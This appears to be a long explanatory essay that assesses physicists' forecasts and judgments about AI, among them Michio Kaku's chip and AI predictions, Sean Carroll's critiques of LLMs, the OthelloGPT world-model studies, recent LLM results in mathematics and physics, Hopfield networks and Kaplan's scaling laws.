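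Several of his forecasts fell due around 2020:

- Kaku wrote in *Visions* that by 2020 flat screens would come in many forms, and that they would eventually be on "the backs of airplane seats", in elevators and on the sides of buses (Goodreads' *Visions Quotes* has the passage). This was right.
- He predicted driverless cars by 2020, according to Speakers Corner's *Michio Kaku Predicts Driverless cars and Synthetic Organs* (2012). This was right, but only just. Waymo opened a taxi service without drivers to the public in part of Phoenix that October, and hardly anyone elsewhere could use one.
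- "By 2020, there will be chips everywhere because chips will cost a penny," he told a conference in Colombia, as RCR Wireless' *Michio Kaku* reports. This was close, since the simplest chips cost a few cents by then.
- He said in 2012 that the word "computer" would vanish from English by 2020, in an interview that National Review quotes. This was wrong.
- In a talk about his 2011 book *Physics of the Future*, he told the Commonwealth Club that within ten years the internet would be in people's glasses, which would recognise faces. This was mostly wrong. Companies did sell connected glasses, but few people wore them, and they didn't generally tell the wearer who was approaching.

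The successes look less impressive next to what specialists were saying. In *What happens when computers stop shrinking?* (Salon, 2011), an extract from his book *Physics of the Future*, Kaku credits the idea of cheap chips in everything to Mark Weiser, a Xerox computer scientist who had explained it to him almost twenty years earlier. In a review also titled *Physics of the Future*, the MIT scientist Gershenfeld (2011) points out that real-time translation, one of the book's forecasts, was already available as an app. He also regrets that the book didn't use data to guide its forecasts.

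According to Wells, Kaku told a 2010 conference that chips might be 1,000 times more powerful by 2020. Doubling every 18 months, as in Moore's Law, would make them only about 100 times more powerful.

### The end of silicon

Kaku's most persistent forecast is about the end of Moore's Law, under which chipmakers doubled computing power by shrinking transistors, the switches on a chip. Once a transistor's layers are only a few atoms thick, electrons leak through them and the chip overheats. In *Technological Notes*, a late-1990s article in The Independent, he wrote that the Age of Silicon would end by 2020, "causing chaos in the computer business", and that Silicon Valley might become a rust belt. In 2011 he wrote that the change would come "around 2020 or soon afterward" unless someone found a replacement for silicon. The same year he told Northside SF that Moore's Law would "flatten out"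 by 2020.

He was right that progress would slow, but it did not stop. Nvidia's largest chip had about 3 billion transistors in 2010 and 54 billion in 2020, so the number doubled roughly every 29 months rather than every 18. Silicon Valley has not become a rust belt, and chipmakers still use silicon.

The physics was sound, but it applied to a particular transistor design. In 2007 Intel changed the material of the leaking layer so that a thicker layer could do the same job, and it later changed the transistor's shape. When chipmakers could no longer make a single processor much faster, they also put many side by side, which suits neural networks very well. To forecast the end of silicon, Kaku needed to know what else engineers could change, and he couldn't learn that from the laws of physics.

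Specialists worried about the same limit. In *What Will Replace Silicon?*, a Time article from about 2000, Kaku quotes an Intel engineer who had warned that there were "no known solutions". He also reports that the physicist Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design, thought the laws of physics might catch up with the industry by 2014, though they hadn't stopped it by then. Other specialists were too optimistic. Bradbury (2001), in *MICROELECTRONICS*, relays press reports that Intel expected processors with a billion transistors running at 20 gigahertz by 2007. Intel managed the billion transistors, but its processors ran at less than 4 gigahertz, largely because faster ones got too hot.

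Extrapolating established trends, the simplest method, worked well for quite a long time. Bell and Gray (1997), two computer scientists who based their forecasts on such trends, cite an industry estimate that a chip in 2010 would hold 450 times as many transistors as one in 1997. Intel's main processor of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors, so the estimate implies about 3.4 billion for 2010. The largest chips of 2010 had between 2 and 3 billion.

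Kaku also changed his mind about what would follow silicon. In Colombia he predicted a post-silicon era "with quantum computing" after 2020, but The Register (2012) reports him saying that the first proper quantum computers wouldn't arrive until late in this century. Kaku (2021), in *Michio Kaku*, an interview with the *LSE Business Review*, repeats the warning about a rust belt a year after the date he had given for it, but doesn't give a new date.

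### Cockroach, mouse, monkey

Kaku usually ranks AI on a scale of animal intelligence. In the *Independent* article he placed the rover then on Mars below a cockroach, because a cockroach knows when to run away. The World Economic Forum (2018) quotes him saying that over the decades robots will become "as smart as a mouse, then rat, then a cat, dog, and monkey". He thinks they might become dangerous at that point, near the end of the century, and even replace humans.

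It is too early to grade the last step, and the others are too vague to grade because he gives no dates for them and no test of whether a robot is as smart as a mouse. Like Hawking, he talks as if intelligence were a single scale, but AI systems now write essays, which no monkey can do, while no robot could fend for itself in an unfamiliar house as a mouse does.

Kaku made more definite forecasts in the *Independent* article, where he was answering roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University who expected robots to surpass human intelligence by 2050. He called them "mathematicians" and said that as a physicist he had to point out some roadblocks, "such as the laws of physics". He wrote that by 2050 people would talk to computers in "a highly stylised and simple English" and would not have robot butlers. The forecast about English is already wrong, since people now talk to chatbots in ordinary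 English. The forecast about butlers isn't due until 2050.

He went wrong partly by assuming that AI would keep using the methods of the time. He wrote that a robot would need several hundred million statements of common sense, such as that mothers are older than their children, before it could reason like a child. LLMs learned facts like this from ordinary text, without anyone having to list them. He also miscalculated when chips would match the brain, which he estimated handles 500 trillion bytes a second. He put the date at 2050 if Moore's Law continued. A desktop computer of the time handled roughly a billion bytes a second, so it would take 19 doublings to match the brain. At 18 months each, that would happen in the late 2020s.

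Kaku had done better in *Visions*. According to *Reason*, he predicted that the first glimmerings of true AI would appear after 2020, as computers acquired common sense and the internet became something like the fairy-tale "magic mirror" that people consult for wisdom. That is a good description of a chatbot, although he now dismisses chatbots as imitators. "After 2020" has no end date, so the forecast could hardly have failed, but most people would say it came true about when he suggested. He also predicted robots with some self-awareness after 2050, which is too far off to judge, and there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

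Other physicists have made fewer forecasts that can be checked. Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, had a degree in physics and mathematics. Physics World's *Predicting the impact of science* (1998) reports that he correctly predicted a Moon landing by 1970, but also expected controlled fusion by 1990 and AI by 2000. Hawking estimated that computers would probably overtake humans within a hundred years, a period most of his readers won't outlive. When Tegmark gave "two, five or 10 years" for superintelligence in 2025, he was reporting what other people think, so his statement could be accurate whatever happens.

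### Do AI experts predict better?

The analysis of 95 AI predictions that Brooks used against Hawking appears to be Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They reported that experts' predictions contradicted each other and looked just like those of non-experts, and that both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away. People have cited this ever since to show that expertise is worthless in predicting AI.

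The comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data contained no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. They counted the 62 predictions with that label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts', so several people, including Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

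Armstrong then divided the predictions by what each person did for a living, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the results:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

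The groups differ, though Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". The people trying to build AGI expected it soonest, followed closely by the futurists. The table can't show who was right, because most of the predicted dates hadn't arrived.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for AGI in large surveys of AI researchers has since moved from 2061 to 2047, and asks whether the researchers were responding to evidence or following the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Habit alone seems unlikely to explain the change. The surveys took place in 2016 and 2023, so researchers who always said "45 years from now" would have given 2068 in the second survey.

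### Recent forecasts by specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence than any available for Kaku because it asks precise questions and compares the forecasts with what happens. In its 2022 tournament, participants gave probabilities for how well AI would do on three standard tests and for when it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold level in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four questions, experts gave what happened an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%.

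One such surprise would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, since things with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence, but the questions were related, so a single misjudgement about AI could explain them all. The participants weren't pessimistic about all technology; they expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

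The institute's newer surveys show the same tendency. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A comment under the article says that the set had only 15 problems and the model solved five. The 2026 forecast was therefore off by about three problems, a smaller miss than the percentages suggest.

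In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task takes a human expert if AI can complete it 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and that METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The same experts put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They have been too cautious about short-term progress, but that doesn't show how accurate their AGI date is, because a system can do well on programming tests and still be unable to replace the best professionals in every office job.

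### Which forecasts do people remember?

Like many others, Kaku underestimated how soon machines would use language well. His more distinctive mistake was to assume that an industry would collapse once transistors could shrink no further. The futurist Ray Kurzweil knew about the same limit but assumed that something else would take over, telling Computerworld that this happens "every time we reach the end of one processing paradigm". The molecular computing he expected didn't arrive, but he was closer than Kaku about whether computers would keep improving. Kaku drew an economic conclusion that went beyond the evidence. Training in physics probably wasn't the problem, since Mead and the Intel engineer knew the physics too.

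A count of Kaku's successes and failures would be of little use, because he has made so many forecasts and given several dates for some of them, so an admirer can cite whichever date proved right. In Colombia he promised the penny chip by 2020, at a 2011 convention covered by TechNewsWorld he said "twenty years from now", and in *A Scientist Predicts the Future* (Kaku, 2014) he said "in a decade or so". Swarajya, looking back at *Visions* after twenty years, praises him for predicting cheap processors and pervasive computing, but a critic would mention his rust belt forecast.

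Selection also affects specialists' forecasts. AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. In the 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues, and most apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right, but people remember the few who predicted it within a decade or two. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted Michie's whole survey as a single prediction in their data.

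The institute's tournament avoids this problem by fixing the questions in advance and grading every answer that falls due. Its results so far show no significant link between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Even an excellent record of predicting devices would therefore be little reason to trust a physicist's forecast about extinction.

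## Were physicists right to dismiss large language models?

Physicists who dismissed LLMs in 2023 were right about many of the mistakes the systems made, but often drew conclusions that those mistakes didn't support. By 2026 LLMs had contributed new results in mathematics and theoretical physics, though some of the critics' arguments implied they never would. People still disagree about whether LLMs understand anything, partly because they mean different things by "understand".

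### What they said

Kaku was the bluntest, telling the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria on 13 August 2023 that chatbots were "glorified tape recorders" (CNN, 2023). He said that a chatbot takes snippets people have put on the web, splices them together and passes them off as its own creation. It can't tell true from false, he said, so a human has to make that judgment. He still thought the technology would benefit society.

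Sean Carroll, a physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, made the most careful case. In *AI Thinks Different*, a podcast episode from 27 November, Carroll (2023) argued that LLMs don't model the world and have no feelings or motivations. He called claims that AGI was close "completely wrong". But he thought the effects of AI would fall between those of smartphones and electricity. He said he was no expert on AI and would change his mind if people showed him why he was wrong.

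David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computing, thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of thing to become AGI. He discussed their limits on a podcast in April 2023, and Tanett (2023) lists the topics in *AGI (with David Deutsch)*. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), a summary of one of his talks, includes the claims that progress in AI is not progress in AGI and that AGIs would be people. An admirer's essay, *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, gives the reasoning behind this, which is that people create explanations that past data didn't contain, whereas LLMs remix what they were trained on.

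While moderating a debate included in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson said that, as far as he knew, LLMs create information "statistically". In CBS News' *Neil deGrasse Tyson on what AI lacks*, he complains that chatbot replies have "no soul" and "no personality". He also wants a treaty against superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal*. These views are compatible, because the treaty is about future machines. He is optimistic about jobs in Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'*, which is also compatible with wanting a treaty, since new jobs could appear even if superintelligence is dangerous.

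Other physicists were impressed from the start, or soon after. Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, released a video on 11 March 2023 called "I believe chatbots understand part of what they say". In her description of the video, which AlexDeM copied to an OpenAI user forum in a post titled *Sabine Hossenfelder*, she wrote that she used to think AI systems were "pretty dumb" but had recently changed her mind. Stephen Wolfram, who trained as a particle physicist before founding a software company, explained that ChatGPT adds one word at a time. But he called its success "remarkable, and unexpected" in the Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* His description of how ChatGPT works was much more accurate than Kaku's.

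### Do LLMs only splice text together?

An LLM doesn't store a collection of web pages to cut up. The largest version of Llama 2, from 2023, has 70 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 140 gigabytes. Meta trained it on two trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), or roughly 8,000 gigabytes of text, which is far too much for the model to store and play back. LLMs do memorise some passages, especially ones that appear often in their training data, so Kaku's description is sometimes true.

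One of Carroll's examples shows why the comparison to a tape recorder doesn't hold in general. He asked ChatGPT to design a philosophy course, and the first reading it suggested was an overview by the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in the *Oxford Companion to Naturalism*. Neither the overview nor the book exists. This is a bad mistake, but a tape recorder couldn't make it, because it can only play back what was recorded.

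LLMs recombine words and familiar patterns of words, but so does most human writing, including new proofs, so this doesn't show that their output contains nothing new. Predicting one word at a time doesn't rule out planning either. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada gave an example in *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Carroll, 2026). When Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model that was writing a rhyming couplet, they found that it had selected the final word, "rabbit", before it wrote the words leading up to it.

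Kaku's remark about truth was fairer. In 2023, ChatGPT could state an invented reference as confidently as a real one, and LLMs still make things up. But a human no longer has to catch every error, because an LLM can catch some by running a program or, in mathematics, sending a proof to a proof checker. Carroll noted in 2023 that GPT-4 already ran a short program when he asked it whether a large number was prime.

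### Carroll's chess question

Carroll argued that LLMs were trained to produce plausible sentences, not to model the world, so it would be remarkable if they had come to model it anyway. To test whether they had, he looked for questions that a system would get wrong if it only knew which words go together.

His favourite was about chess. He asked GPT-4 to imagine a board whose opposite sides count as adjacent (a torus), so that a piece can leave at one edge and come back at the other. He then asked whether one could say if White or Black would generally win.

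The answer takes three steps. In the usual starting position, White's pieces are on rows 1 and 2 and Black's are on rows 7 and 8. Joining the top of the board to the bottom puts row 1 next to row 8, so White's king on e1 is next to Black's king on e8. White moves first and can take it. (White's queen, one bishop and one knight could take it too.)

GPT-4 replied that the board "introduces a fascinating twist" and that White might keep some advantage from moving first, and it cited a lack of data. Carroll called this "highly sophisticated nonsense". The question tests whether a system can apply one changed rule to a familiar layout and follow the consequences, and GPT-4 plainly hadn't done so.

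Carroll concluded that GPT-4 had no model of the board. But GPT-4 answered without working anything out first, and most writing about unusual forms of chess is about strategy. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Sripada illustrated the difference with a puzzle he credits to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: if Julia has two sisters, how many sisters does her brother Martin have? A model that answers immediately will probably answer two, while one that can reason step by step can work out that there are three girls. GPT-4 may therefore have had information about boards that it didn't use in its answer.

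Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of later models on Carroll's question. A correct answer would now prove little, since his transcript has been online since 2023 and a model may have learned the solution from it. A better test would change the question so that the published answer is wrong. For example, if only the left and right sides of the board are joined, the kings are no longer adjacent and White can't capture anything on the first move. A model that still answered that White wins immediately would be repeating the published answer.

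Newer models still make similar mistakes. *Retroactively Validated Hype*, a January 2026 post on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, discussed a chatbot that had mishandled a question about chess with relabelled pieces. The post speculates that telling the chatbot to focus might have helped, as it helps people. Even the best models sometimes attempt illegal moves in full games of ordinary chess.

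In another of Carroll's tests, ChatGPT warned him that he would burn himself on a skillet he had used in a hot oven the day before. In August 2026 he described a newer, similar question, about how someone who lives 500 feet from a car wash should get there to wash their car. He said LLMs advise walking, which leaves the car at home. Sripada, hearing the question for the first time, admitted that he had been about to give the same answer.

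Carroll was too hard on GPT-4 in one case. He asked whether the product of two integers becomes more likely to be prime as the numbers grow, and expected to hear that the chance is always zero. GPT-4 answered that the chance was small and got smaller. This was right, because Carroll, as he acknowledged, had forgotten to exclude the number 1. If one picks two whole numbers at random from 1 to 10, their product is prime 8% of the time, for instance when they are 1 and 7. From 1 to 100, it is prime 0.5% of the time. GPT-4's later answer that the product of two integers greater than 1 is "almost always" composite was wrong, because such a product is always composite.

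### A network that learned Othello

Carroll admitted that an LLM's good answers can't show whether it has a model of the world, and its bad answers can't either. A better method is to look inside a network trained on a world so small that the researchers know everything about it. Kenneth Li and colleagues had done this a year before Carroll's episode, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

They used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Knowing which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the current colour of every disc.

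Li's team trained a small language model on millions of games, each written only as a list of moves, with no description of the board or the colours of the discs. The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, even in games with an opening that the team had removed from the training data. This is strong evidence that it hadn't just memorised games.

The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. At best, the probe was wrong about roughly 2% of squares. When they applied the same method to an untrained network, the probe was wrong about roughly a quarter.

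A probe might find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the network's internal activity mid-game to make it represent a disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position. This is good evidence that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves. Neel Nanda later found that a simpler probe works if it looks for whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white.

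Later researchers questioned how much of a model this was. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two others found that the network apparently tracks the board with many separate rules that each cover only a few squares, whereas a person who knows how to play applies one rule everywhere.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues were more critical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). When they retrained Othello networks on new tasks, the networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. The team also trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths well without learning Newton's law of gravity. When they retrained it to predict forces, the force law it appeared to use was nonsense and changed with the sample of data.

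So Carroll was wrong to see no reason why training on sequences should produce a model of the world. There was already evidence in 2023 that it could, from the Othello network and from the map coordinates that Gurnee and Tegmark had found in Llama 2. He was right that a system can predict well without having the model a physicist would want. But he set an odd standard by expecting to find statements such as "space is three-dimensional" stored in the network. The Othello network uses information about its board without storing any such statements.

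### Can LLMs produce new science?

Carroll said in 2023, correctly, that no good scientific theory had come from an LLM. His explanation was that LLMs were trained on what people had already said, so they would only repeat it. If this explanation were sufficient, it would apply to every later LLM and to most physics students, since they also learn from what people have already said.

The clearest counterexamples come from mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. Claude did not prove the Riemann Hypothesis, as Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* makes clear. But James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who works on primes, told the magazine that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the paper seemed to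 provide one, and his judgment counts for more than Anthropic's.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unpublished model, the one it had used for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. It is therefore too early to count the manuscripts as 722 discoveries, and the number doesn't measure their importance. But if even a few of the new results held up, the argument that LLMs can only repeat known mathematics would fail.

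Many mathematicians evidently expect some of OpenAI's claims to hold up. *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*, by the physicist Matt von Hippel on 4 gravitons, describes a collection of more than 100 reactions to the claims, in which mathematicians wonder how they personally will cope with what AI can now do.

Physicists can judge LLMs on problems in their own fields. Andrew Strominger, a theorist at Harvard, was unimpressed by early versions of ChatGPT, whose answers sounded clever but proved unsound on inspection. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that when a former student left physics for OpenAI, Strominger told him that physics needed him more. Strominger later agreed to try a more powerful version, and in February 2026 he co-wrote a paper on gluons, the particles that hold quarks together.

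The paper concerned scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. Anthropic (2026), in a review of that month's AI research, says that the main result was that a certain amplitude isn't zero, and that people identified the problem. The model simplified long expressions and found a general formula. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* describes how the method soon gave results for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, as well. An LLM therefore did something new and useful in physics, but it didn't decide what was worth calculating.

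In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz, another Harvard theorist, gives a more detailed account of working with an LLM. He supervised Claude through more than 110 drafts of a paper and found the model "impressively capable", but so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to tell whether its work was right. He says AI can't yet do science from start to finish, though his prompts got Claude to do frontier research that it couldn't have done three months earlier. Anthropic published the article, but it dwells on Claude's sloppiness, which an advertisement would be unlikely to do.

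Von Hippel set a test in advance, which is rarer and more useful. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, posted on 4 gravitons on 7 August 2026, he said he would start to worry when AI solved one of the big outstanding problems in his old field, scattering amplitudes. One example was calculating a six-particle amplitude to nine loops. Each additional loop makes the answer more precise but the calculation enormously harder. He chose such problems because they seemed to need more computing power than academics could get.

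Within weeks, people at Anthropic had used Claude to do the nine-loop calculation, for about $1,000. The company then paid von Hippel for his time to write an article about it, which it published as *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. He says he gave his own opinion, but that he hasn't seen the logs of what Claude did. Other scientists can try similar problems with the model, because it wasn't an internal one.

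The result met his challenge only in a sense, because he had wanted to see an AI get around a limit on computing power, and the calculation needed far less power than he expected. The calculation also followed a known method, and another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Von Hippel concludes that if you think someone with better programming skills or expertise from another field could solve your problem, AI probably can too. He doesn't think this applies to quantum gravity, where he says physicists have enough technical skill but disagree about which unwelcome consequences to accept.

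After the article came out, readers sent him "breakthroughs" they had made with AI that journals wouldn't publish. 4 gravitons' *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* points out that most of the senders had picked the wrong specialist, which is a bad sign. An LLM can help an expert get a new result, but it can also help someone else write confident nonsense. Schwartz's experience suggests that the user needs expertise to tell the difference.

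### Did progress stall?

None of the dismissals above clearly predicted that LLMs would soon stop improving. Kaku came closest when he told CNN that computing was moving on to a quantum stage, and Deutsch thinks AI could improve a great deal without getting any closer to AGI. But many other critics did predict a stall, and test results from 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had corrected errors and cut the set to 43 problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't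 plausibly explain such a large rise. The people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so the score measures skill at solving problems, not at finding new ones.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Carroll was testing. It consists of small games without instructions, and a player has to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. A model takes the test through a harness, software that connects it to the games and manages what it remembers. In September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the test's developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, uses to compare models fairly. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The gap shows that a good part of a system's ability can come from this software. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is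 AGI.

A critic could reply that the approach of 2023 did stall and that companies added something else. Today's systems write out their reasoning, use other programs and are trained heavily on getting answers right as well as on predicting text. This is a fair point against anyone who says that predicting the next word was enough, but it doesn't support the claim that systems built around LLMs were a dead end.

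LLMs may still hit a limit, but these tests can no longer show one, because scores near 100% leave no room to measure improvement. Still, as 4 gravitons puts it, anyone who thinks there is a limit needs "to argue for it". Deutsch argues that nobody can program a machine to create explanations because nobody knows how people do it. Yet engineers often build things that work before anyone can explain them, and nobody programmed the Othello network to represent a board. Deutsch's claim would be easier to test if he said what output would count as a new explanation. A proof containing a new idea may not qualify, but a physical theory that made surprising and correct predictions surely would, and no LLM is known to have produced one.

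### Do they understand?

Hossenfelder thinks that understanding something means having a useful internal model of it, according to TwinMind's *I believe chatbots understand part of what they say. Let me explain*, a machine-made summary of her video. She argued that ChatGPT had such models of language but not of the Earth. When she asked whether Windsor in England or Toronto was further north, it gave both latitudes correctly and then chose Toronto, which is further south. By her definition, understanding comes in degrees, and the Othello network understands a little about Othello. Penrose would say that the network understands nothing, because it isn't conscious.

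Carroll has since changed his mind on a related question, whether LLMs think the way people do. In 2023 he was sure that they didn't. He was particularly struck that they couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry", a mistake no literate adult would make. Sripada explained to him that LLMs receive words as tokens and seldom process single letters, so the mistake comes from the form of their input rather than from how they reason.

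Sripada also described experiments in which LLMs behave like human subjects. They recall the first and last words of a list better than those in the middle, for example, and have trouble with the sentence "the horse raced past the barn fell". His own team told a small model that a crayon was red, gave it a rule that swapped red and blue, and asked for the crayon's colour. The model had more trouble following the rule when it was very long, as a person would. Carroll said that the conversation had "shifted my credences in important ways", though he added that human-like thinking isn't the same as consciousness.

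Mitchell, whose puzzle Sripada borrowed, disagrees with him. She told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure how machines think (Strogatz, in *The Joy of Why*). As a warning, she cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. Sripada's results could mislead in a similar way, because two different mechanisms can make the same mistakes. The new theorems don't settle the question either, since an alien intelligence could prove them as well as a human one.

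## What have physicists who moved into AI research contributed?

Physicists who moved into AI research developed the scaling laws of 2020, which changed how companies decide what to build. They also contributed some promising ideas about how neural networks work internally. The scaling laws came with bad advice about how to use computing power, which other researchers corrected two years later by training over 400 models. Few claims about AI from physicists who are public figures are tested that thoroughly.

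### Memories as low-energy states

Physics and neural networks were connected long before LLMs existed. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist who had moved into biology, described a network that recalls memories in roughly the way a magnetic material settles into a low-energy state. Each atom in such a material acts as a small magnet pointing up or down, and the atoms influence one another. The material tends to end up in an arrangement of ups and downs that has less energy than others.

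In Hopfield's network, every unit has a value *s* of +1 or −1, and every pair of units has a connection strength *w*. The energy is

*E* = −∑ *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> *s*<sub>*i*</sub> *s*<sub>*j*</sub>

where the sum covers each pair once. To store a pattern, one sets each *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> to the product of the two units' values in that pattern. Suppose four units store the pattern +, +, −, −. All six pairs then contribute −1, so the energy is −6. If one unit has the wrong value, the three pairs that include it contribute +1 instead, and the energy rises to 0. The network goes through its units and flips any whose flip would lower the energy, which corrects the mistake and restores the memory.

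A network can store several patterns by adding together the connection strengths for each one. Too many patterns interfere with one another. In the 1980s, physicists used methods from the study of disordered magnets to calculate the limit, which is about 14 random patterns for every 100 units.

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, who had studied physics under Hopfield, developed Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine. It uses the same energy function but adds chance, so a state with energy *E* occurs with probability proportional to *e*<sup>−*E*/*T*</sup>, where *T* acts as a temperature. Ludwig Boltzmann had used this formula for gases. The machine also has hidden units that don't correspond to anything in the data, and it learns by adjusting its connections until the patterns it produces by itself resemble its training examples.

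### Was it physics?

Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said it chose them because both "used tools from physics" to develop the methods behind today's machine learning (*The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024). Some physicists objected. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote on social media that he found it hard to see a physics discovery in the work and suspected AI hype had influenced the award.

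He has a point, since neither network revealed anything new about nature, and Hinton is a computer scientist. But physics prizes have also gone to inventions, including the integrated circuit and the blue LED. Discover Magazine's *Nobel Prize in Physics Spotlights Key Breakthroughs in AI Revolution* notes that both men drew on statistical physics, the study of how large numbers of particles behave together.

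How much that physics contributed to AI is less clear. The Japanese engineer Shun'ichi Amari had described a similar memory network in 1972. Developers don't build LLMs out of Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines. They train LLMs with backpropagation, which draws little on physics, though Hinton helped to popularise it.

Hopfield, who was 91, spoke about the dangers of AI on the day of the announcement. He called recent advances "very unnerving" and warned of a possible catastrophe, according to CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024). He compared AI with biological engineering and nuclear physics, two other powerful and hazardous technologies he had watched develop. The Thaiger's *Nobel laureate Hopfield warns of AI's catastrophic potential* reports that it troubled him as a physicist that people don't control AI or understand its limits.

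Hopfield's warning is more modest than Hawking's and easier to defend. Each flip in Hopfield's network provably lowers the energy, so the network must eventually settle, but nobody can prove anything comparable about what an LLM will do. That is a good reason to study LLMs, as Hopfield asked, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

### A simple question about size

Jared Kaplan worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory before taking up AI in about 2019. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) recalls that friends kept telling him AI was becoming important, but he didn't believe them because people had been working on it for 50 years. Everyone said that big data mattered and that larger models did better, so when he did start, he asked how big and how much better, which he calls "the dumbest possible question".

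He also asked what sort of curve the improvement followed. AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, and he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. If error falls exponentially with a model's size, each extra billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) removes the same fraction of it. If error follows a power law, each doubling of size removes the same fraction, so improvement continues for much longer but keeps getting more expensive.

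Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found a power law. When nothing but size limits a model,

*L* = (*N*<sub>c</sub> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant, about 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>. *L*, the loss, measures prediction error. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and calculates minus its natural logarithm, and *L* is the average. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

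Making a model ten times larger lowers its loss by 16%, because the loss is multiplied by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.84. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 10%. With 15 billion parameters, the loss is 1.93 and the typical probability is 14%. Doubling the size lowers the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

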